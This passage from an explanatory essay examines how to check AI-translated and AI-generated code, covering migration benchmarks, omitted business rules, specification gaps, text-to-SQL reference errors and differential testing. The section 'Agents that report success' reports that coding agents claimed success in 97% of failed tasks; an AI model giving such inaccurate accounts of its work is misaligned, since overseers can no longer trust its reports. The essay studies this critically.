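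If three of Vals AI's ten systems were ungradable, GPT-6.1 Sol would have scored about 100% on the other seven, which would remove most of the conflict between the two scores. But the scores could differ this much even if both tests were sound, because the tests cover different programs.

AI systems do much better on small programs than on large ones. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), another benchmark with hidden tests, compared four agent configurations in February 2026. On average, they passed 91.3% of tests on projects with fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 15.3% on projects with more than 50,000. Newer models would do better on the large projects, but a benchmark made up of small programs will still give higher scores. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026), Java versions of three COBOL programs, ranging from 430 to 4,114 lines, matched the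 originals in every accepted test case. Both versions ran on ordinary computers instead of a mainframe, so the tests could have missed differences that depend on the mainframe.

It also matters whether a success rate counts tests or whole programs. Suppose ten programs have 100 tests each. If nine programs pass every test and the tenth passes 79, the average pass rate is 97.9%, and nine programs are ready for use. The average is also 97.9% if nine programs fail two tests each and the tenth fails three, but then no program is completely right. Having 97.9% of programs pass every test would be a much stronger result than either.

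ProgramBench has 200 tasks, and an agent completes one only if its program passes every test, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*. The best score Vals AI reports is 19%, by Claude Fable 5.2. The tasks are harder than migration because the agent can run the original program but can't read its source code.

Some teams use a looser standard than either. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes how JP Morgan Chase ported Codex CLI, a coding agent, from 648,000 lines of Rust to 41,000 lines of Python. The team refined the port using its scores on public benchmarks for coding agents. High scores are a sensible goal for a team that wants a good agent in Python, but equal scores wouldn't show that the port was equivalent to the original, because two agents can solve the same share of tasks while doing different things on each.

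### What agents leave out

Benchmark scores don't show what was wrong with the programs that failed. Alves, Politowski and Montandon, in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, looked at this in a business system, over twenty years old, that a Brazilian company sells to shopping malls. It is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. Before the migration, Alves, who maintains the system, listed 331 "instructions" in 12 of its features: 160 business rules, such as a check that a code doesn't already exist, and 171 database operations.

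Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then migrated each feature to C# using the model Opus 4.6, from a single prompt and with no corrections along the way. Alves ran the old and new versions through the same scenarios, compared the resulting database records, and checked by hand whether the new version preserved each rule.

| Complexity | Features | Instructions | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
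| Low | 6 | 75 | 92% |
| Medium | 4 | 126 | 81% |
| High | 2 | 130 | 47% |
| All | 12 | 331 | 70% |

(The 92% averages the separate scores for rules and database operations. Counting all 75 instructions together gives 91%.)

Of the 100 instructions that failed, the agent implemented six wrongly and left out the other 94. In 42 cases it skipped a neighbouring part of the feature, such as a data import, a report or an email notification. In another 42 it covered the main feature but dropped a single rule or database operation. In the remaining ten it left out connections to other parts of the system. All of the missing code was in the files the agent had received.

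The rounding and sorting errors in the previous section came from translated lines that looked right, but in these failures the line is often missing altogether. A reviewer who reads only the new C# code will see nothing wrong. Staff would soon notice a missing report, but they would have no reason to notice a missing validation rule until someone entered bad data.

One of the six wrong implementations concerned mobile devices that send in meter readings. The old program checks whether a device already has a synchronisation record, updates the record if so, and creates one if not. The C# version always creates one. Suppose a new device synchronises on Monday and again on Tuesday:

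| After | Visual Basic | C# |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 record, dated Monday | 1 record, dated Monday |
| Tuesday | 1 record, dated Tuesday | 2 records, one for each day |

A test that starts with an empty database and synchronises once would pass. In the purchasing module, the old program can email the managers who must approve a request, and the request stays pending until they approve it. The C# version saves the request as open and sends no email, so the request doesn't wait for approval.

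The agent did better when the rules were in one place. It reproduced over 90% of the rules in three of the four medium-complexity features, where the original programmers had put them in well-organised classes. It often missed rules scattered through the code for on-screen forms. For example, the original form that lists brands shows only brands whose number is above zero, but the agent migrated the list without this filter.

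Two high-complexity features account for 69 of the 100 failures, and without them the overall score would be 85% instead of 70%. One person made all the judgements. The model tested is also now well behind the best. In version 1.0 of Vals AI's benchmark, the slightly newer Opus 4.7 scored 44% and Opus 5.5 scored 67%. The agent would probably also have done better if a person had corrected it.

### Agents that report success

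Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026) found in *Legacy-Bench* that in 97% of failures the agent believed it had solved the task, so it had no reason to correct its mistakes. They work for Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid and offers help to companies with legacy systems. The same article reports that Droid outperforms its rivals. Factory therefore has an interest in showing that the work is hard and that the choice of agent matters.

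Legacy-Bench contains hundreds of tasks in COBOL, Fortran, Java 7 and other old languages, with hidden tests. Twelve combinations of model and agent passed between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks. Agents' success rate was about twice as high for bug fixes as for new features, and about twice as high for new features as for migration. These results are from April 2026, with models such as GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, so they understate what current agents can do.

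The 97% figure may have held up better, since it depends on what the agent can observe. When a Java program fails, it often prints an error with the line number, which the agent can use to try again. A COBOL program more often produces a wrong number without an error message. In one payroll task, an agent's program calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which made the totals wrong. The program ran normally and passed 24 of 29 hidden tests.

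If the 97% figure applies to the best combination, and that agent also reports success whenever it succeeds, it would report success on about 98% of tasks, but only 43% of those reports would be true. Someone who already knew the 42.5% pass rate would learn almost nothing from the agent's report.

Tchourakov and colleagues conclude that how hard a migration is depends on the target language, because agents can check their work in a language they handle well. In their own results, though, agents migrated Fortran to C++ at a reasonable rate but rarely succeeded in migrating COBOL to C++, so the source language must matter too.

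### Migrating without a test suite

Old programs often lack the tests that benchmarks come with. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026), by the French AI company Mistral, describes work for a European energy operator whose reservoir simulator had 300,000 lines of Fortran 77 and no test suite. Mistral migrated the first 40,000 lines to C++.

Before any translation, the team built a parity harness, which is code for comparing the two versions. It had three parts:

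1. Fortran routines that save the program's values at chosen moments.
2. A C++ test framework that loads those values and compares them with the new code's results.
3. Written instructions that tell agents how to use both.

The two versions had to agree on the final results and on intermediate values that the operator's engineers considered critical. Comparing intermediate values helps identify which module went wrong and can reveal errors that cancel out before the final result.

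A small example from Mistral's article shows why comparing the text wouldn't be enough. The Fortran code computes the density of gas in every cell of the reservoir, using one row of a table that another part of the program has selected. The C++ version looks up a row for each cell according to its pressure. Suppose the table gives a density of 10 at pressure 100, rising by 0.08 per unit of pressure, and a density of 18 at pressure 200, rising by 0.06. If the Fortran program has selected the first row, the results are:

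| Pressure in the cell | Fortran | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 14 | 14 |
| 250 | 22 | 21 |

The C++ is equivalent to the original code only if the rest of the program never leaves a cell with the wrong row, although the C++ looks more sensible. Mistral simplified the code for the article, so the example isn't evidence of an error in the real simulator. A parity harness would catch the difference only if a saved run contained a cell like the second one.

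Mistral needed three attempts to find a workable method. In the first, one agent spent a week translating the Fortran subroutines separately. The result worked, but it was Fortran in C++ syntax, with the same global variables and jumps. In the second, different agents planned, coded, tested and reviewed. The code improved, but the agents eventually hit bugs they couldn't fix and stalled.

In the third attempt, a person ran the agents module by module, with fewer than about 10,000 lines of Fortran in each. An engineer from the operator reviewed the proposed C++ design before the agents wrote any code, and people reviewed the code and requested changes before accepting it. Mistral sells this kind of work, and its article gives no count of defects found afterwards.

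The first attempt had the same weakness as C2Rust, whose output keeps the style of C. The US defence research agency DARPA is funding work on this problem through its TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust), which aims for automatic translations that read like the work of a skilled Rust programmer. Code in that style can't follow the original line by line, so it is harder to compare with the source, and checking has to rely more on tests.

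AI companies also use parity harnesses on their own software. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* describes an engineer who ported a program from Python to TypeScript without a ready-made test suite. The engineer wrote seven realistic scenarios, treated any change in behaviour as a bug, and ran the entire migration three times, improving the instructions and discarding the code after each of the first two runs. This works because agents make a complete rewrite easy enough to repeat, but the engineer tested all three versions on the same seven scenarios. If no scenario synchronised a device twice, an error like the one in the meter-reading system could have survived every run.

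## What if the source is a specification?

A tester who has only a specification can't run it to see the right output. In the interest calculation described earlier, the COBOL program drops the third decimal, which anyone can discover by running it. If the source is the sentence "add 3.75% interest to the balance", it doesn't determine whether 46.296 becomes 46.29 or 46.30, so whoever writes the program has to choose. A language model makes many such choices in one program and may not mention any of them.

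When the source is a specification, the program may not meet it, which tests and proofs can reveal. The specification itself may also be incomplete, ambiguous or wrong, and then a program can meet it and still do something the specification's author never wanted.

### "Return the list sorted"

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns a list of players sorted by score, lowest first. An obvious formal version is that the output r must be in order:

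> for all positions i < j, score(r[i]) ≤ score(r[j]).

This Python function meets the requirement on every input:

```python
def sort_players(players):
    return []
```

An empty list counts as sorted because it has no two positions to compare. This is a vacuous pass, a check that succeeds because it never makes the comparison it should. To rule this out, the specification also has to require that the output be a permutation of the input, with every player appearing exactly as often in both.

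For a list of plain numbers, these two requirements determine the output completely. For players they don't, because two players can have the same score. If the input is Ana with 2 points, Ben with 1 and Cal with 2, in that order, the possible outputs compare as follows:

| Output | In order | Permutation | Ties keep their input order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
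| Ben, Cal, Ana | yes | yes | no |
| Ben, Ana, Cal | yes | yes | yes |

Someone who cares about ties has to add the third requirement, which programmers call stability. Python's built-in sort is stable, but C's `qsort` isn't guaranteed to be, so programs that meet the same two-part specification could rank tied players differently in different languages. Even with the third requirement, the specification doesn't cover a player with no score. ≤ has no meaning for a missing number, so the author has to decide where that player goes, as the designers of MySQL and PostgreSQL did.

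### Proving that code meets a specification

In languages such as Dafny, Lean and Verus (an extension of Rust), a programmer can write the requirements next to the code, and a checker accepts the program only with a proof that it meets them on every permitted input. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write code from formal specifications and prove that it met them. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Success means only that the code meets the specification provided. If the specification for a sorting function required only that the output be in order, the checker would accept a function that always returns an empty list.

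Models had more trouble when they also had to write the specification. In *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 Lean tasks, the best model got the specification right, neither too loose nor too strict, in only about half of the tasks. *CLEVER* (2025) asked models to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, and then write code with a proof. No model completed all of these steps for more than one of the 161 problems.

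Those were models of 2025, and AI has since become far better at writing proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, as the news site Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, and published the outcome as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Nobody has to read the whole proof to trust the result, because the computer checks every step. But someone does have to read the statement that the proof establishes. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has a statement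 of the hypothesis that reads roughly like this:

```lean
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
  → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s isn't −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is one half. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes the point where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns an arbitrary one there.

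A mistake that makes a specification too strong tends to be easier to notice than one that makes it too weak. If this line left out the exception for −2, −4 and so on, the statement would be false and impossible to prove, and people would notice. If it covered only real numbers instead of complex ones, it would be true and much easier to prove, because the only real zeros are the ones it excludes. Lean would accept the proof, but the proof would have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis.

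Mathematicians have known what the Riemann hypothesis means since 1859, and many of them can check a one-line formal statement of it and the definitions behind it. A specification for a payroll system is much longer, and perhaps only a few people in the company know what it should contain. Better provers don't reduce the work of checking that specification, so it becomes a larger share of the work left for people.

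### Questions in English

Most specifications are written in ordinary language. The best-studied case is text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a person's question about a database into a query. Nearly all the errors are silent. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the mistakes of one such model, CodeS, on two collections of questions, Spider and BIRD. On Spider, 168 of its 170 wrong queries ran without an error, as did 658 of its 667 wrong queries on BIRD. In the ByteHouse test of SQL translation, by contrast, most failed queries didn't run. The likely reason for the difference is that a text-to-SQL model can write in a dialect it knows well, so its mistakes are mainly in interpreting the question.

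Liu and colleagues collected 999 wrong queries and 1,019 correct ones, and sorted the errors into nine categories with 31 subcategories. Eight categories cover errors in columns, tables, values, operators, conditions, functions, clauses and subqueries, and the ninth covers everything else. They asked six models whether each query matched its question. The models were right 75% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing.

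GPT-4o, one of the two best models, flagged 85% of the wrong queries but also 31.5% of the correct ones. At those rates, if a company ran it on 1,000 queries, 100 of them wrong, it would flag 85 of the wrong queries and about 284 of the correct ones. More than three quarters of its warnings would be false alarms, and it would miss 15 wrong queries.

When the models also had to name the type of error, their success varied widely:

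| Error in the query | Models that named it correctly (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Sorts in the wrong direction | 58–83% |
| Omits a condition stated in the question | 36–71% |
| Omits an implied condition, such as a check for NULL | 0–14% |
| Converts between types wrongly | 0–9% |
| Keeps or removes duplicates wrongly | 0–7% |
| Uses the wrong type of join, such as one that drops students with no courses | 0% |

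A model may notice an error without naming it, so these scores understate what the models can detect. Some of the categories are also small, and current models would probably do better than these models from 2024 and early 2025. Still, the errors at the bottom of the table involve missing values, types and duplicates, which also caused many of the differences between SQL dialects. Users seldom mention any of these in their questions. For example, someone who asks for "students and their grades" usually doesn't say to exclude students whose grade is NULL.

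A request in English can also have several right answers. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that a request for "a list of customers" might correctly return their names, their ID numbers or both, but most scoring software allows only one reference query. A model that uses another reasonable interpretation gets no credit.

### When the reference query is wrong

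Text-to-SQL evaluations usually run the model's query and a person's reference query on one database and compare the results. In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) tested how often this method accepts a query that is not equivalent to the reference. For each accepted query, they used a solver to search for a database, with at most five rows per table, on which the two queries give different results. If the solver found one, they ran both queries on it to confirm the difference. They also used the databases found for one system to test the other systems' queries.

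They applied this to ten systems on BIRD's 1,533 questions. Every system lost between 10 and 14 percentage points, and the ranking changed. These were the top four under the official test:

| System | Official test | After the search | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.3% | 57.8% | 1st to 4th |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 59.1% | 2nd to 1st |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 55.0% | 3rd to 6th |
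| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 59.0% | 4th to 2nd |

Not all the differences that the official test missed were mistakes by the systems. Klopfenstein and colleagues manually inspected 50 of the 207 differences that the search had exposed for CSC-SQL, and only 26% were mainly the system's fault. Another 10% came from ambiguous questions, and in most of the rest the reference query was wrong. If the sample is typical, about 54 of the 207 are real errors by the system, or 3.5% of all the questions.

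One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database marks a normal level with either `-` or `+-`. In simplified form, the two queries select patients like this:

```sql
WHERE rnp != '-' OR '+-'        -- reference
WHERE rnp NOT IN ('-', '+-')    -- generated
```

The reference query excludes only `-`, although it looks right when read as English. In SQL, `'+-'` is a separate condition, which SQLite treats as false. Both queries return 28 August 1989 on BIRD's database. If the youngest patient in another database had the normal result `+-`, the reference would return that patient's birthday and the generated query would not.

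Another question asks how many male patients in a certain group did not stay in hospital. The reference counts examinations, so it counts a man twice if he had two, while the generated query counts each man once. Klopfenstein and colleagues call the question ambiguous, since a hospital might want to measure its workload. But the generated query seems to fit the question better, because the question begins "How many male patients".

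Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for wrong reference queries and confirmed 106 in BIRD by hand, or 6.9% of the set. In one, the question asks for patients born after 1 January 1980 with an abnormal fibrinogen level, where normal means between 150 and 450. The reference query selects them with this condition:

```sql
FG <= 150 OR FG >= 450 AND Birthday > '1980-01-01'
```

Liu and colleagues note that levels of exactly 150 and 450 are normal and shouldn't count. Their note omits a second error. SQL applies AND before OR, so the birthday condition restricts only patients with high levels, and the query also counts someone born in 1950 with a level of 100. The query had already passed through the benchmark's original annotation and a later check for such mistakes.

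Wrong references also affect *NL2SQL-BUGs*. Liu and colleagues cleaned the references first, but then labelled a generated query as correct if its results matched the reference's on one database. Some of the 1,019 queries labelled correct may therefore be wrong on other data, and a model that correctly flags them loses points.

Better test data helps with the query part of this problem. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) generates several databases for each pair of queries, including cases such as duplicates and NULLs, and shows the user any database on which the results differ. The user still has to decide which result answers the question.

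Harder questions make automatic checking less complete. GPT-5 passed the official test on 57 of 135 questions from the newer benchmark Spider 2.0. SpotIt could compare GPT-5's query with the reference query for only 29 of those 57, and it found a difference in eight.

### The same question in 16 dialects

The same question in English may need a different query on each database system. *UniQL* tests whether models can write the right query for each system. It provides a reference query in each of 16 dialects for every one of BIRD's 1,534 questions. The models are given the question, the table definitions and the name of the dialect, and they get one attempt.

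| Model | SQLite | Oracle Database | Teradata | Average of 16 | Right in all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8% | 63.8% | 37.7% | 54.6% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 34.3% | 38.4% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.5% | 60.6% | 35.9% | 50.5% | 18.0% |

Claude and Gemini score almost the same in SQLite but very differently in Oracle Database. When Claude answered a question correctly in SQLite, it also answered it correctly in all the other dialects only 34% of the time. A model's SQLite score is therefore limited evidence of how well it will work on another system. The researchers think the models' familiarity with each dialect explains part of the pattern, since Oracle Database has abundant public documentation and Teradata probably appears less often in training data.

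The averages understate what models can do. The questions come from BIRD, where Klopfenstein and colleagues estimate that even a perfect system might not score much above 80% because some reference queries are wrong. In UniQL, people reviewed the translated queries that automatic checks couldn't settle, including ones where the original didn't specify how to break ties. But if a wrong reference translates cleanly, the same mistake appears in every dialect, so a model that understands the question correctly fails it 16 times. The models are also mostly from 2025.

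### Building a known program from scratch

OpenAI's MultiLangBench sets a much larger task. According to OpenAI, a model must build a SQLite-compatible database engine in each of 20 programming languages. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the tests on average. Like the migration scores, this average doesn't separate silent errors from other failures.

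"Compatible with SQLite" is a short specification, but anyone unsure what it requires can run SQLite to find out. For example, SQLite evaluates `3 * 2 || '1'` to 63, so the new engine should too. In this respect the task is closer to migration than to writing new software. SQLite's code and manual are also public, so the models were probably trained on both. A company that commissions a new payroll system has neither advantage, so a model's score on the SQLite task may overstate how well it would build the payroll system.

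In *NL2Repo-Pro*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an agent a written specification instead of the original program. Their benchmark has 150 tasks based on real software libraries with a median of 74,000 lines. The agent receives an overview and a specification for each feature, and has to build the library without network access. They warn that a test pass rate can overstate how much of the result works. For example, a library that passes 90 tests on reading files and fails all ten on saving them scores 90%, even though it cannot save a file.

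Specifications are hardest to write for the systems that companies most want to replace. Documentation is often incomplete, the original developers have left, and some business rules exist only in the code, as OpenAI notes. A team that writes a specification from the documents and then discards the old program may lose those rules and have no way to discover that they are missing.

### Choosing among several programs

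Without an original program, a tester can still compare several attempts at the same task. If two programs for one specification give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong or the specification allows both. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, use this idea to choose among a model's answers:

1. The model writes several candidate programs, either from repeated runs of one prompt or from up to 18 rewordings of it.
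2. A fuzzer, which generates test inputs automatically, runs one of the candidates and keeps inputs that reach new parts of its code.
3. All the candidates run on those inputs.
4. The system divides the candidates into two groups by how they behave and returns the most central program of the larger group.

This method needs no existing tests and no further calls to the model after the candidates are ready. It improved results for all four models that He and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that it assumes agreement suggests correctness.

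Suppose the task is "return the second-highest score". For 90, 80 and 70, every reasonable program returns 80. For 90, 90 and 70, a program that counts each player returns 90, while one that ignores repeated scores returns 70. If seven of ten candidates return 70, the method will choose one of those seven. If the user wanted the score of the player in second place, the vote has discarded the right answer, 90. The rewordings don't help, because replacing "write" with "compose" leaves "second-highest" ambiguous.

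The value of a vote depends on whether the candidates err independently. If each of 11 candidates has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if the model misreads 30% of tasks and every candidate shares the misreading, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many candidates there are. Candidates from one model have the same training and prompt, so their errors are probably somewhere between these extremes.

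The choice of inputs can also hide a disagreement. The fuzzer explores only one candidate. If that program has no separate code for repeated scores, a list with a repeat may reach no new code, and the fuzzer may discard it. The candidates could then agree on every input they receive, even if they handle repeats differently.

The SpotIt study provides some evidence from ten systems by different developers, although several build on related models. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but wrote queries whose results differed from the reference query's on some other database. The reference was wrong in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and all ten systems were wrong in two. A human reference is therefore suspect when every system differs from it, but the systems' agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

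Disagreement among the candidate programs may be more useful than their majority vote. They give different answers for the list 90, 90, 70, which shows exactly what the specification left open. Only the user can decide whether the answer should be 90 or 70. A system can show them the list and ask, rather than return the majority's program without telling them there was a choice.

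## How does differential testing find silent errors?

Differential testing runs the original program and its translation on the same inputs and flags every difference in output. When the original still runs, it supplies the right output for any input, so a tester doesn't need to take a vote among candidate programs or work out the expected results by hand. A computer can therefore try millions of inputs, but the method finds an error only if one of those inputs exposes it.

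### The procedure

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer company Digital tested C compilers. Testers generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and looked for programs whose behavior depended on the compiler. One compiler treated the condition `if (1.1)` as false, although C counts every non-zero number as true. Ludwig and colleagues report that Csmith, a later tool that works the same way, found hundreds of bugs in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM.

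When compilers disagree, any of them could be wrong, and McKeeman suggests siding with the majority. Translations are easier to judge because the original program or query supplies the expected results. McKeeman also recommends differential testing for replacing an old compiler, where the new one has to reproduce the old results whether or not they were correct.

For a translation, the procedure is:

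```text
build the original and the translation
for each generated input:
    run the original from a fixed starting state
    run the translation from the same starting state
    normalise both outputs
    compare return values, printed output, exit codes, files and data
    if anything differs:
        rerun the original with checks for undefined behaviour
        if the checks find none, save the input
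shorten the saved inputs and group them by cause
```

Normalising removes irrelevant differences, such as the time at which each program ran, but it can also remove differences that reveal errors. If the programs print invoices, replacing every date with the word DATE prevents false alarms when the printing dates differ, but it also hides a wrong due date.

Digital's testers looked for undefined behaviour by rerunning each suspicious program with a function call in place of every arithmetic operator. The function checked for violations of the C standard, such as shifting a number by more bits than it has. If it found one, the testers discarded the case.

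A random test can be hundreds of lines long even when only one line causes the problem. Digital's system shortened tests by trying changes such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and kept each change if the problem persisted. It typically reduced programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

Differences must be grouped by cause because one mistake can produce thousands of them. Hassnain used an AI assistant to trace the differences to causes in the Rust code, which gave 180 candidate defects. Hassnain excluded 12 that depended on undefined behaviour or on inputs that the original's documentation rules out, and eight more for other reasons, leaving 160 in the final count. In a check on 12 cases, Hassnain agreed with the assistant about the cause of all nine that counted as defects.

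### Boundary values and random inputs

Many errors occur at the edge of a range. Hassnain's scripts therefore give each integer argument the lowest and highest permitted values, the powers of two, the numbers next to them, and some values in between. Powers of two are useful because integer types overflow there. For example, a function that returns 32 bits instead of 64 gives a wrong result at 2³¹. This list would miss 191,950, the bracket limit in Blain's tax program, so it makes sense to also test the constants in the source code and their neighbours.

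McKeeman calls command-line options, configuration files and environment variables "forgotten inputs". Hassnain ran translated utilities with one or two options at a time, on files including empty, binary and large ones. One utility, `tail`, prints the end of a file, and `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes. The Rust version printed the last three lines, an error that varying only the files would not have exposed.

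Testers who don't know where the errors are can generate inputs at random. As with sampled rows of data, n independent inputs all miss a defect with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the share of the generator's inputs that expose it:

| Share of inputs that expose the defect | 10,000 inputs miss it | 30,000 inputs miss it | 1,000,000 inputs miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 5% | almost never |
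| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% |
| none | always | always | always |

The 5% in the first row reflects a general rule. If n random inputs from a generator reveal no difference, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the generator's inputs would reveal one. The rule applies only to inputs from that generator, and customers may enter very different ones.

The last row describes a real case from *Syzygy* (2024), which reports translating Zopfli, a compression program with over 3,000 lines of C, into Rust, mostly with OpenAI's o1 models. After a repair, the Rust passed tests on a million inputs, each between ten and ten million characters long. Hassnain tried an empty input, for which the C program writes a closing block but the Rust writes nothing. The original generator could not have exposed this difference, however many inputs it produced, because it never produced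 an empty one.

Widening the range of input lengths would have helped only a little. If the generator had chosen lengths evenly from zero to ten million, each input would have had about a 1 in 10 million chance of being empty, so a run of a million inputs would still have had a 90% chance of missing the error. Deliberately trying an empty input would have found it in one test.

The comparison in that experiment may also have been too weak. *Syzygy* describes it as a check that the two programs achieve the same compression ratio. That ratio depends only on the length of the output, so wrong output of the right length would pass.

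### Coverage and a second model

Like the fuzzer in the previous section, a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code. It then changes them to make further inputs. This helps it get past checks that purely random data would almost never pass, such as one for a required file header.

A test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. In the tax program, incomes of 150,000 and 200,000 fall on either side of the comparison with 191,950, yet the COBOL and the faulty Python give the same result for each income. The million Zopfli inputs reached 95% of the lines and 83% of the branches, which are the possible outcomes of a program's decisions. Mutation analysis measures the quality of tests more directly than coverage does, by planting bugs and counting how many the tests catch.

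Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation*, use a second AI agent to search for differences. Their system, ACToR, is unrelated to the ACTOR translator that Hassnain tested. It works like this:

1. The first agent translates the C into Rust that passes 15 starting tests.
2. The second agent reads both programs, tries inputs, and writes a fuzzer suited to them. It then submits three new tests on which the outputs differ.
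3. The first agent revises the Rust to pass all the tests so far, with a limited number of attempts.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3, for ten rounds in total.

On six small C programs, Li and colleagues scored the results with handwritten tests that the agents never saw:

| Method | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no search for differences | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no search for differences | 94.7% |
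| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ACToR | 98.2% |

The loop reduced Sonnet 4.5's failures from 10.8% to 1.8%, which was better than a stronger model did without it. These are older models, but the loop also improved translations by other models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Li and colleagues then translated 57 standard utilities, such as `ls` and `cp`, into Rust. They had no handwritten tests for these, so they built a rival system whose second agent tried to increase coverage instead of finding differences. They ran each system's translations on the other's tests. ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the rival's tests, and the rival's translations passed 58.4% of ACToR's.

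The gap of 37 points overstates the difference in quality, because ACToR's tests are harder, having been selected to expose errors. Still, the rival system had used its own tests to improve its Rust, and those tests had missed many of the errors that ACToR's tests exposed. The fuzzer contributed little, since removing it lowered ACToR's score on other systems' tests only from 73% to 71% on the six small programs. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling an agent to look for differences.

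Running ACToR on the 57 utilities cost $1,634, about twice as much as the rival, and took about two and a half hours per program. It handles only command-line programs that do one thing at a time and give the same output on every run.

### Translating several versions of the source

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, discusses ways to test a program when nobody knows the right output. One is metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for related inputs. For example, sorting a list of numbers and sorting a shuffled copy should give the same result.

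A translator's input is itself a program. If two versions of a program mean the same thing, their translations should also behave the same way. Researchers can write by hand the changes that turn one version into another, or have a language model write them. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the use of language models for this.

Ludwig and colleagues' system, Kaizen, makes 15 kinds of change to a program, such as renaming a variable, inserting a block that never runs, or adding a misleading comment. It keeps a changed version only if it compiles and gives correct results on the developers' test inputs. A model translates the program's main computation from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors, to OpenMP, which works on many kinds of hardware. Kaizen then runs the original and the translation on generated inputs,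 which include extreme values, random values, and variations on earlier inputs.

The researchers tested three small models on 16 scientific programs, with 1,583 versions in all. These are some of the results for a model based on the old Code Llama:

| Program | Translations that compile | Translations that match on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Cross product of two tables of numbers | 100% | 61 of 61 |
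| Estimating map values between measured points | 99% | 43 of 92 |
| Image processing (Winograd convolution) | 94% | 0 of 252 |
| Nerve cell simulation | 100% | 0 of 393 |

The map program gives the best evidence for testing several versions. All of its versions meant the same thing, but the model translated fewer than half of them correctly. A test of only one version could therefore have suggested that the model handles this program well or that it can't handle it at all. Some of the variation may come from randomness in the model's output, and translating one unchanged version many times would show how much.

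The model had dropped a line from the nerve cell simulation. The developers' three inputs didn't expose the error, but some of Kaizen's did. One of those simulated 1,280 cells for a single time step, less work than any of the developers' inputs, so exposing the error didn't require a larger test.

The zeros are harder to interpret. A translation counts as correct only if it matches the original on every generated input. For the nerve cell program and two others, the original CUDA code failed on some inputs where the translation passed. A single such input could make every translation count as wrong.

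Some errors depended on the size of the data. In one program, a translated loop stopped at the number of threads, 128, instead of the number of columns, 768, so it left 640 columns unfilled. On data with 128 columns or fewer, it would have filled them all.

### Testing without production data

Even when testers can use a company's real records, those records may not cover unusual cases. Just as Horizon generates rows to test SQL translations, the Locksmith Loop generates test data for COBOL programs that a rule-based tool has translated into Java. Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express describe it in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*.

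The Locksmith Loop replaces the files, databases and other programs that a COBOL program uses with stand-ins, so the testers control every response the program receives. Six search algorithms then look for combinations of inputs and responses that reach new branches. One tries every pair of values for any two fields, because many COBOL conditions depend on two fields at once.

All six search algorithms got stuck within two or three branches of each other. An AI agent then makes the same change to both programs, such as forcing a particular database result at the start of a section that the search couldn't reach. The system keeps the change if it reaches new branches and both programs still enter the same sections, perform the same external operations in the same order, and finish with the same values in their variables.

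| COBOL program | Lines | Branches reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-source program | 430 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) |
| Medium open-source program | 924 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) |
| Internal program | 4,114 | 397 of 432 (91.9%) |

The Java passed all the accepted tests, including 166 for the internal program, because the agent could revise the translator whenever the two versions disagreed. The perfect score therefore doesn't estimate how often the Java would be wrong on new inputs. The system also reached some branches only after changing the programs, and the unchanged programs may never run that code with the same values.

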